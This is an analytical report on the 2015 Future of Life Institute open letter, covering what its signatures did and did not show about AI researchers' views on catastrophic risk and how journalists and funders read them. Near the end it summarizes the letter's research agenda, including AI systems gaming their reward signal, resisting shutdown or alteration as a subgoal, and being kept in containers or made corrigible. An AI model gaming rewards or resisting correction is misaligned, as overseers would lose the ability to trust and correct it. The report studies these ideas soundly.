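# What signatures on the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI showed about researchers' beliefs

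## The January 2015 letter and why its signatures mattered

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a short open letter calling for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want as they grow more capable. The institute, a volunteer organisation that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others had started the year before to reduce threats to humanity's survival, released the letter on 11 January 2015. Thousands of people signed it, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), also signed, as did Tom Dietterich, then president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

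Journalists and advocates soon cited these names as proof that AI experts took the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously. But the letter never uses the word "catastrophe", and its most negative phrase is "potential pitfalls". People read so much into the names because they had argued throughout the previous year about whether anyone who understood AI was worried about it.

This report uses two terms from that quarrel throughout. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes civilisation-scale harm, up to and including human extinction. Existential risk is narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster from which civilisation recovers after a century would be catastrophic but not existential.

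Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid process in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or its successors. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes the classic argument for it, which I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, made in the 1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a machine better than itself, and repeating this process would leave human intelligence far behind.

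### The dispute of 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. The charity evaluator GiveWell summarized the book's central argument in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Bostrom argued that AI could advance quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, and that the first system to do so might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. High intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, and Bostrom thought it technically easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Almost any open-ended goal also gives a capable system reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself, and humans are made of usable atoms and might try to switch the system off. Extinction could therefore follow without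 malice, as in Bostrom's example of a factory AI that pursues paperclip production until it has converted the Earth into paperclips.

Each step is open to doubt. GiveWell's staff found the scenario plausible enough to prepare for, but they pointed out that it requires a system that chooses its own actions across a very wide range of domains, and that narrower tools might transform the world first. They were also unsure how quickly the scenario would unfold. Chess programs took decades to go from playing like a good tournament player to beating every human.

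The public argument was cruder. *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015), in the newsletter of the University of Georgia's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, collected warnings from 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking, together with Tegmark, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in October that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that its developers were "summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

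The people giving these warnings were mostly physicists, philosophers and businessmen, and critics used that against them. In May 2015 Slate Star Codex, a blog sympathetic to the warnings, described how the sceptics' reply had changed. Around 2007 they had said that only cranks on the internet believed in the danger. Once Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had spoken up, they said that a few academics and businesspeople might believe in it, but "never real experts in the field". The blogger clearly thought the sceptics were changing their standard after it had been met. Still, it was fair to ask what experts in the field believed, since people who build learning systems know some of the systems' limits that a cosmologist doesn't, though they perhaps have no special ability to forecast the next fifty years.

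Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) made the retort most directly, asserting that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". The article came out that January, after the letter, and relied on four researchers: Dileep George and Scott Phoenix of the start-up Vicarious, LeCun, and Bengio. All four appear on the letter's list of prominent signatories. Both sides could therefore cite the same people, which is a first sign that signing the letter did not necessarily mean fearing superintelligence.

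Both camps treated expert opinion as the main point of dispute. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published that December, raised the question of whether readers should worry, then went straight to a survey of highly cited AI scientists. GiveWell's staff thought mainstream computer scientists had paid limited attention to the subject before the letter appeared, and had been trying to find out why that community had engaged so little with arguments like Bostrom's. The public signatures of well-known AI researchers on a letter from an institute devoted to existential risk seemed to supply the missing expert opinion.

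### A closed conference in Puerto Rico

The letter came out of "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference the institute held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it with support from the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, both of which he had helped to found. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) puts attendance at roughly 70 researchers, while the institute's own review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), puts it at about 80 people, including lawyers and economists.

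The organisers kept the press out. They had planned the meeting for at least six months without alerting reporters, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, records that they announced the event only after it was over. They also applied the Chatham House Rule, which the institute took to mean that nobody would share a participant's talk or statements without permission. Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) explains this as a way to get candid discussion, and it may well have worked. As a result, although most speakers later posted their slides, outsiders cannot check what the participants said to one another about catastrophe in the days before they signed.

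The programme does survive, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). After a morning of overview talks came four sessions of three hours each:

- the effect of AI on jobs and the economy;
- how and when researchers might create human-level AI;
- "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?";
- law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars.

One of the four sessions was on superintelligence, and its title left the matter open. The speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell and the only academic AI researcher among them. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, sat on the panel with the novelist Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that advanced AI endangers humanity. By contrast, nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising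 committee worked in AI, including all three DeepMind founders (Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman), Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

Two accounts suggest that the weekend changed minds. Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety beforehand, and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". Open Philanthropy, a funder whose staff had attended, gave a similar account in *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, saying that the event drew prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety and seemed to lead many of them to take it more seriously. Both sources were friendly to the institute, since Conn was writing for it and Open Philanthropy was explaining why it was giving it money. Their impression may still be right, but near-unanimity in such a mixed group also suggests that the letter contained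 little anyone would object to. The mood probably helped too. Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, recalled it as positive and collegial in a 2023 magazine article, *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, whose names later mattered most, are missing from the institute's long caption to the conference photograph. The caption is not a full list of participants, but the three may well have signed without attending any of the discussions.

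### Drafting, release and purpose

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote the first drafts of the letter and of the longer research document attached to it, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. All three were on or close to the worried side of the 2014 dispute, but they did not write alone. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the article version of the research document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) credited two colleagues with major input and thanked many others for comments, including Dietterich, Hassabis, Horvitz and Selman. The law professor Ryan Calo also contributed substantially, according to the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015).

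The letter came out in January 2015, although the institute's page now dates it 28 October 2015. The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), is dated 11 January. So is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which reproduces the full text and counts over 70 signers, about as many people as had been in San Juan. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) reports that the institute issued the letter on the Sunday, which was the 11th. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) followed on the 12th and directed readers to the letter at an older web address. The October date most likely comes from a move between websites. Conn mentions that the institute launched a new site that autumn, and the institute's page on the January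 conference also carries an October date.

In a Bloomberg article of 4 February 2015, Tegmark described the letter's aim as finding common ground between people alarmed by superintelligence and AI researchers who took the alarm as an attack on their work. That sense of attack was real enough that Russell and colleagues answered it in print, writing that critics had called their agenda "anti-AI" and that they "vigorously" contested the label.

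Others involved emphasised different aims. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press while raising nearer problems, such as a mortgage lender's software digging too far into an applicant's data. Selman said superintelligence was one thing to worry about, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people building beneficial machines. In an account published that week by CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, the university's co-organisers said human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and argued for starting on "today's challenges" in order to be ready for it. Staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were delighted that the AI community was giving more attention and acceptance to the kind of research they had long been pushing for.

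These aims are compatible, and a letter based on common ground has to accommodate all of them. But because the letter was broad enough for both Selman and Bostrom to sign, it is hard to infer from a signature which of their views the signer shared.

### Three claims behind one signature

Much of the later confusion comes from running together three claims that a signature might support:

- The research claim: research on making AI safe and beneficial is worth doing now.
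- The risk claim: advanced AI has a real, non-negligible chance of causing catastrophe.
- The priority claim: this risk is among the most important problems to work on now.

An engineer who wants self-driving cars to brake reliably but thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can accept the research claim and reject the other two. Someone else can accept the risk claim and go no further, just as people who buy fire insurance can believe a fire could happen without believing that fire is their biggest problem.

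AI researchers had publicly taken the first of these positions well before 2015. Horvitz and Selman chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09, and the letter names it as a forerunner. Russell and colleagues quote the panel's subgroup on control, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and a shared sense that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable.

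A small poll from the weeks after the letter gives a rough idea of how common it was to support research into AI's risks without believing that AI threatened human existence. The University of Georgia's Institute for Artificial Intelligence emailed its students, staff, alumni and associates and got a little over 70 replies. Of those who replied, 66% thought it worthwhile to fund research into AI's possible negative effects on society, and 68% did not believe that AI would ever pose a significant threat to human existence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 34% must have held both views. Among the eleven current or former faculty members, seven supported the research and nine did not believe in the threat, so at least five held both views.

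The institute itself called the survey unscientific, and the questions do not exactly match the three claims. "Negative societal effects" covers far more than unsafe machines, and a respondent could deny a "significant threat" and still put the odds of disaster at one in a hundred, which many people would call non-negligible. Even so, the poll makes it hard to infer fear of extinction from support for research.

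In August 2015, GiveWell's staff wrote that they were uncertain how far the signers saw themselves as endorsing research on loss of control over advanced AI. They reasoned that if the signers did mean to endorse it, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously, and if not, well-placed experts had signed the letter without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern. The second possibility may be a good reason for a funder to act, but it means the signatures might show nothing about whether the signers believed in the danger.

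## How journalists and advocates presented the signatures

On 12 January 2015, CNET published a story by Statt headlined "Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines". Statt began by writing that a "sociopathic supercomputer" was decades away but that experts were already working to stave off the worst. He wrote that the signers had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI did not grow beyond humanity's control. The letter recommends research on making AI beneficial, alongside the research that makes it more capable, but it contains no such pledge.

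The BBC's headline from the same week, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong in the same direction, since nobody who signed had promised to rein in research. The article itself was better. It mentioned the hope of ending disease and poverty, gave research on job losses as a short-term example, and described the long-term task as limiting the damage if an AI system running infrastructure broke down. But it introduced the institute as a body trying to prevent risks that could wipe out humanity, and it closed with an interview about the end of the human race that Hawking, a physicist, had given in December, a month before the letter came out. Readers would have finished the article thinking about extinction.

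Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015), also published on 12 January, put a picture of the Terminator above a report that hundreds of people had signed a letter "promising artificial intelligence (AI) won't end humanity". The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research* followed the letter more closely, although it too went straight on to Hawking's fears. AFP wrote of preventing "dangers to society", which could mean unemployment as well as extinction.

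Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* is unusual because its author had signed the letter. The article quotes the letter at length and stresses that the signers did not want a ban on AI research, but it also says they called for "responsible oversight", which isn't in the letter. Even this signer's article had a headline that called the letter a warning, though editors often write the headlines.

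Most of these stories implied the risk claim by treating two groups of signers as one. The headlines referred to experts or scientists, but the fear came from Hawking and Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Both men had signed, so the stories could accurately have reported that some signers feared extinction. CNET's headline attributed the fear to "Artificial Intelligence Experts", a much stronger statement that needed evidence from AI researchers.

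### The rebuttal in Popular Science

A Popular Science writer attacked the coverage within days. The writer called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair", described the BBC's headline as a falsehood, and pointed out that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted any of the researchers who helped write the letter or the research document. The writer interviewed Selman and Krakovna, who were unhappy with the emphasis on superintelligence. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, posted by 15 January on the technology forum Slashdot under the name malachiorion (2015), the writer accused reporters of getting the letter wrong "on purpose".

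The accusation of bad faith is hard to support, because haste would explain most of the errors and the article partly attributes them to speed. But the rebuttal was right about the letter's wording.

The article's claims about the signers' beliefs were weaker than its claims about the letter's text. The writer granted that some AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence but put them "in the extreme minority", without giving a count or a survey. The main source was Selman, who thought the subject deserved the attention of "a few people" and compared it to physicists calculating the effects of a cosmic cataclysm as a pure research question. His view is a very modest version of the research claim and, like Hawking's, can't be taken to represent all the signers.

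Musk then announced that he was giving $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would administer the grants. In a video he said one could construct scenarios "where recovery of human civilization does not occur". The Popular Science writer added an update admitting to having "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps to having underestimated how panicked Musk was. The update corrected the account of the organisers and their donor but did not establish what the AI researchers who signed the letter believed. The writer noted with some irritation that the new quotation again came from someone outside the field.

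The organisations closest to the letter had been more careful in their own announcements, which kept to the claim about research. Galef, writing for the institute, said only that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described a call for "more research" and listed Bostrom and Yudkowsky as AI safety researchers, separately from the professors and company scientists. The institute was less careful about press coverage, and its page of sample coverage links to the BBC, CNET and Popular Science without comment.

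### Scott Alexander's "petition on AI risks"

In May 2015 Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, cited signatures on the letter as evidence that AI researchers were concerned about risk. He was tired of articles that quoted the same few sceptics, usually LeCun and Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu, as if they spoke for the field, so he published his own list of researchers who took the risks seriously. In the entry for Shane Legg, he wrote that Legg and his DeepMind co-founders "have signed the Future of Life Institute petition on AI risks" and that they had made an ethics board a condition of joining Google.

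The phrase makes a letter recommending research sound like a petition about danger, and a reader who had not seen the letter would take the three signatures as support for the risk claim. But Alexander's case did not depend on the signatures. He quoted books, talks or interviews for nearly everyone on the list, and for Legg he had a doctoral dissertation and an interview that discussed superintelligence directly. His only evidence for Hassabis and Suleyman was their signatures and the ethics board.

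The list also supports less than its title, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, suggests. To qualify, a researcher needed strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI", where a singularity is roughly the point when machines advance beyond human understanding and control. The "and/or" meant that researchers could qualify by expecting a singularity soon, even if they didn't fear it. David McAllester, a machine-learning professor in Chicago, was clearly worried and called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The roboticist Hans Moravec, however, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, thought superhuman AI might be 20 or 30 years away and said he would not offer many opinions about it. The list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried,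 but it can't show how many were, because Alexander chose people who had made statements of this kind.

One commenter raised the related concern that people who expect spectacular progress in AI may be more likely to enter the field, just as people who hope for life on Mars may be drawn to studying the planet. Alexander replied that readers could discount AI researchers as biased as long as they did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, because then they could never trust anyone. Another commenter pointed out that both groups might be untrustworthy, for separate reasons. That is logically correct, and it would weaken the sceptical experts' testimony as much as that of the worried ones.

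### What sceptics and believers already agreed on

Alexander also argued that the sceptics and the believers barely disagreed. He read the sceptics as repeatedly making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and that anyone demanding a ban on AI research was an idiot. Alexander accepted both and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Bostrom, for example, expected human-level AI later than the average researcher did in a survey he had helped to run. That left the question of when to start preparing, and he thought the two positions were nearly identical there too. Both sides thought that a couple of bright people should probably begin on the preliminary problems and that nobody should panic, though sceptics put more emphasis on not panicking and believers on beginning the work.

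His best evidence came from two supposed sceptics who had both signed the letter. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising were "very unlikely and very far in the future", people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Horvitz had told an interviewer that the stakes were high enough to justify effort even if the chance of such scenarios was small.

These remarks do show agreement, but it is agreement on the research claim. Both men defended early work by arguing that it would be worth doing even if the danger were remote, and someone can accept that reasoning while believing almost anything about the size of the risk. Suppose a research programme costs $10 million, as much as Musk's gift, and would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. Put the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion, a figure chosen purely for illustration. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe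 without the programme, the programme is worth its cost whenever

0.1 × *p* × $100 trillion > $10 million,

which means whenever *p* is greater than one in a million. Someone who puts the probability at one in a hundred thousand should pay for the programme, and so should someone who puts it at one in ten. Their shared support says nothing about which of them is right, or about how many researchers there are of each kind.

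Readers of the post made this mistake. When one commenter compared AI risk to "Pascal's Mugger", a thought experiment in which someone extracts money by making a huge threat that has a negligible probability of being carried out, another replied that the probability could not be tiny, because the post showed that many AI researchers were concerned and wanted people to work on safety. But LeCun and Horvitz had defended safety work without assuming that the probability was sizeable.

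Alexander admitted that the agreement did not extend to the hardest question. Whether people can safely wait depends largely on whether there will be a "hard takeoff", a jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it that is too fast for anyone to respond. He saw "less evidence than I'd like that most AI researchers with opinions understand" this possibility, or any of the technical work on AI risk. He gave the example of an expert who dismissed superintelligence because smart computers "won't create their own goals", although Bostrom's worry was about machines that pursue the goals people give them. If Alexander was right, many researchers had not considered the argument for catastrophe, so their support for modest research did not show whether they would accept it.

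Later accounts soon left out the admission. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) recommended the post on the institute's site on 24 May and quoted its passages on common ground, but not the one on hard takeoff. She concluded that AI researchers dislike hype and favour studying the possible dangers. Her conclusion still states the research claim accurately, and with more restraint than "petition on AI risks".

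### The December 2015 exchange with a think tank

At the end of 2015, advocates used the signatures to defend themselves against the charge of hostility to technology. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had called the promoters of beneficial AI "AI detractors" in a report and written of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on 24 December in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They found the label bizarre for an agenda that "thousands of AI researchers, including many of the world's leading experts" had endorsed in two open letters.

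Taken literally, this repeats the claim that the researchers had endorsed a research agenda, whose goal Russell and Tegmark described as ensuring that AI research could continue. The figure is doubtful because the editor's note to the Future of Life Institute's letter in *AI Magazine* gives a count of nearly 7,000 "persons", a broader category than AI researchers. Counting two letters together also obscures what people had endorsed. The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* (2015) presented the other letter ahead of its release at an AI conference on 28 July. That letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and a researcher could sign it out of fear of an ordinary arms race, without having any view on superintelligence.

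Other parts of the reply come closer to making the risk claim. Russell and Tegmark cited Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as pioneers who had seen that superhuman AI could be a problem for humanity. They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should "hide potential risks to humanity" to protect their funding, which assumes that researchers saw such risks. But their direct argument for long-term safety research relied on neither the number of signers nor an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Atkinson had said that superhuman AI was a long, long way off, and they answered that the toughest questions might take decades to solve, so it made sense to start work now even if nobody needed the answers for many decades.

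Atkinson conceded much of this. In comments to CNET that ITIF reproduced in January 2016, he said it was "not inappropriate" to raise the safe and responsible development of AI, but objected to a tone that "scares people". He still thought Musk was giving "aid and comfort to the Luddite community". By then, a professed opponent of the movement accepted something close to the letter's central recommendation, which suggests that agreeing with it was weak evidence that someone was worried about AI.

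### How effective altruists used the letter

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, had a practical reason to care what the signatures meant, because some of them were deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, is the best-documented case. Its reading of the letter changed over eighteen months.

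In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the Puerto Rico conference "a major update". Its staff wrote that the letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise saw "real risks on which meaningful preparatory research can and should be done". They were attributing both the research claim and some form of the risk claim to the signers. It is unclear how strong a form they meant, because "real risks" could range from faulty software to extinction, although the phrase appeared in a post about global catastrophes. They did not infer the priority claim, and they ranked biosecurity first and placed AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

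GiveWell's August report on AI risk was more cautious than the March statement, expressing doubt about whether the signers had loss of control in mind. But it confidently cited the machine-learning researchers who had recommended more work as a reason to think that progress was possible. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can see real risks in AI without expecting anyone to lose control of it. Still, the March statement alone doesn't give the funder's full view of the signers, because the funder's staff qualified it five months later.

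That same month Open Philanthropy explained why it had granted the institute $1,186,000 to supplement the research competition Musk had funded. It said that the competition had attracted more good proposals than Musk's money could cover and that a new academic field needed early support. The letter appears only in the explanation's list of sources.

The funder made the priority claim separately, as its own judgement. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), published on 17 September, announced that staff had raised the priority of AI risk and were considering a full-time hire. In 2016 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that the cause was outstanding because it was important, neglected and open to useful work. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.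 He argued partly from the claims that leading AI researchers had little incentive to engage with the risks and that dedicated technical work was scarce. It would have been hard for him to argue this while believing that the leading researchers on the letter's list already held the priority claim and were acting on it.

Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours likewise said he had based a profile of AI risk on conversations with people including Bostrom, Tallinn, a leading professor of computer science, and Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher at DeepMind.

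Karnofsky described most precisely how the letter affected his views. In 2012 he had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise endorsed arguments like Bostrom's, and had guessed that they knew of strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to engage. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he said the letter was too broad to be "a clear endorsement of the arguments in *Superintelligence*". But from the letter, reports from the conference and everything else he had learned, he concluded that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. The published summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), mentions the conference reports and the reception of Bostrom's book but not the letter.

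Karnofsky was therefore inferring that there was no refutation of the risk claim, which is a weaker conclusion than the claim itself. The signatures could have given little support even for that, because a computer scientist with a decisive objection to superintelligence could still have signed a letter asking for reliable and beneficial systems. His inference must have rested more on the reports from San Juan, which outsiders can't check because of the conference's confidentiality rule.

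Karnofsky also concluded that no academic field, computer science included, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, because those risks mix technical and social questions that no discipline had taken up. If he was right, the January headlines look worse, because a list of eminent AI researchers is not expert testimony about catastrophe, whatever the signatories believed. He also worried for a time that the letter and Musk's gift had made the cause less promising for a new donor, since it might no longer be neglected after so much attention.

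## What the letter and its research document asked people to endorse

The letter is only four paragraphs long, so anyone can check Karnofsky's judgement that it was too broad to endorse Bostrom's arguments. The copy that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted on 11 January 2015 matches the text now on the Future of Life Institute's site, so early and late signers agreed to the same sentences. One way to test the letter is to look for a sentence that a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion would have to reject.

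### The letter, claim by claim

The letter opens with a short history of the field. For about twenty years, researchers had concentrated on building "intelligent agents", systems that perceive an environment and act in it. Shared mathematical methods, more data and more computing power had then brought successes in tasks such as speech recognition, machine translation and driving. The sceptic can accept all of this. Bostrom's scenario also involves agents, but this definition is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner.

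In the second paragraph, the drafters wrote that once a technique leaves the laboratory, small gains in performance become worth large sums, which attracts more investment in research. They reported a "broad consensus" that AI research was "progressing steadily" and would probably affect society more and more. They also described the end of disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". This is optimistic but claims only that the outcome is conceivable, though a sceptic who expects little of AI might find it inflated.

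The letter gives AI's "great potential" as the reason to research how to avoid "potential pitfalls", but doesn't mention how bad or how likely those pitfalls might be. Mass unemployment, a series of fatal crashes by self-driving cars, and the extinction of humanity would all count.

The letter's third paragraph said it was timely to study how AI can benefit society as well as how to make it more capable, since the field had mostly developed techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommended "expanded research" to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Someone who had just read *Superintelligence* would take those last words to describe the problem of controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers, while an engineer who writes software for lifts would consider them a truism.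 The word "must" sets a requirement without predicting that systems will fail to meet it. "Expanded" also leaves room for different views, because it doesn't specify how much more research is needed.

The letter's last paragraph says that research on making AI robust and beneficial is "important and timely" and that there are concrete directions to pursue "today". This is probably the letter's most substantial claim, because many people thought it was too early to do useful work on the safety of superhuman machines. They could still endorse the claim because it covered all research on robust and beneficial AI, and engineers were already proving properties of ordinary software in 2015.

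Someone sceptical of catastrophic risk could sign the letter without reservation, and so could someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in two but thought research could help. People who wanted AI research stopped would have had trouble signing, since the letter celebrates its progress, as would those who thought computer scientists should leave the social effects of their work to others. Neither group is defined by its estimate of the danger. A signature also doesn't show how much priority the signer gave AI over other problems, because the letter's word "important" does not rank it above or below malaria or nuclear war.

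The Popular Science writer was right to find even the letter's darkest passage "not ominous at all", but it is harder to say the same of the research document attached to it.

### The short-term half of the research document

The version that the Future of Life Institute dated 23 January 2015 has about 5,040 words, excluding references and footnotes, divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the document | Words | Share |
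|---|---|---|
| Summary, introduction and conclusion | 560 | 11% |
| Short-term: economic impact | 450 | 9% |
| Short-term: law and ethics | 560 | 11% |
| Short-term: computer science | 1,480 | 29% |
| Long-term: opening argument | 180 | 4% |
| Long-term: verification | 325 | 6% |
| Long-term: validity | 570 | 11% |
| Long-term: security | 250 | 5% |
| Long-term: control | 670 | 13% |

Short-term research takes up 49% of the text and long-term research 39%.

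The drafters asked economic questions that would suit a government commission on employment, such as which jobs machines would take over and in what order, how wages would change, and whether a basic income might help. They noted that unemployment often goes with unhappiness and isolation, and proposed studying people who don't need to work, such as the aristocrats of antiquity and many present-day citizens of Qatar, to learn what allows them to flourish.

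"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks which legal rules would best secure the safety benefits of self-driving cars. If the cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits. The document also covers privacy, the professional duties of computer scientists and how a car should weigh a small risk of injury against certain damage to property. The most serious legal and ethical topic is autonomous weapons, which it warns might make governments more willing to fight or set off "accidental" wars. A reader could be very worried about that without expecting machines to escape human control.

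The computer science part is the longest in the document, and it sorts the ways a system can go wrong under four headings:

- verification, or "Did I build the system right?";
- validity, or "Did I build the right system?";
- security, which means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system;
- control, or "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a formal specification. The document's example is the operating-system core seL4, whose proof gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify because they act in surroundings their designers only partly know, and because many of them learn. Learning theory offers guarantees, typically that the system's error will be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. But these mostly hold under simplified conditions, and even then require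 impractically large amounts of data.

Validity concerns what can still go wrong after a successful proof. A verification theorem has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ,

where φ stands for the designers' assumptions about the world and ψ for their requirements. The theorem can be true and the system still harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what people really wanted. The document takes an example of the latter from the textbook by Russell and Norvig. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and is able to empty its container. It will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again, because each round adds to the total. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. No further proof would have caught the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable"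 to check the requirement against.

The vacuum cleaner has the same fault as Bostrom's paperclip factory: it achieves its goal to the letter, with results its owner hates. This shared fault helps explain how the two camps could work from one agenda. Yet the vacuum cleaner's owner loses only a clean carpet and can switch the machine off. To expect a catastrophe, a signer would also have to believe that such machines will become far more capable and harder to stop, and a signer could recognise the fault in a household robot without believing either.

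The short-term passages on security and control are similarly practical. They cover software flaws like the Heartbleed bug, which had exposed data on many websites, and how a self-driving car should return control to its driver.

### The long-term half

The long-term part repeats the four headings for AI systems that "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". Under verification, the problem specific to these systems is self-modification. Before a system rewrites itself, its designers would like a proof that the new version will reason reliably. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, which blocks the obvious way to certify a successor that reasons with the same power. The drafters wrote that it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome this obstacle.

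The main topic under validity is how to give a machine human values. Writing them all down may be impossible. Even translating the law literally into a formula for a machine to maximise was far beyond the methods of the time, and it would work badly because legislators assume that people will interpret laws flexibly. A sophisticated system trained by reward may learn to manipulate the reward signal instead of doing the task. The drafters suggested having machines learn values, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers what that person wants. This part also includes abstract work on the foundations of decision-making, such as how an agent with limited computing time should reason.

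If researchers don't solve those problems, they might still keep a system in a "container" that limits what it can affect. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists this under security, as a defence against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outside. The paper suggests that if containment proves too hard in general, it could be better to design each system together with its container.

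The passage on control comes closest to Bostrom's book. If a system chooses whatever actions best complete its task, then avoiding anything that would stop it from working on the task is "a natural subgoal". Such a system "would rationally avoid" being switched off, redirected or substantially altered. The research document proposed work on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist such changes. It also reported a related argument that gathering resources and securing freedom of action are useful for many tasks, so systems with quite different goals may pursue both. It listed possible remedies, such as giving a system goals of limited scope or making it care much less about the distant future, and suggested experiments on simple systems that show the tendency.

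The document mentions superintelligence and the intelligence explosion by name only after this, in a closing passage of about 295 words, or 6% of the whole. That figure understates how much of the text bears on catastrophe, because the pages on shutdown and resources contain the main steps of Bostrom's argument without his conclusion. The 39% for all long-term research overstates it, because better proofs about software or a sounder theory of decisions would be worth having even if nobody ever built a dangerous machine. Anyone who read the whole document would still have come across the subject, and the Popular Science writer's description of the letter and document together as "remarkably even-handed" doesn't prepare a reader for the pages on control.

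### Which probability was "non-negligible"

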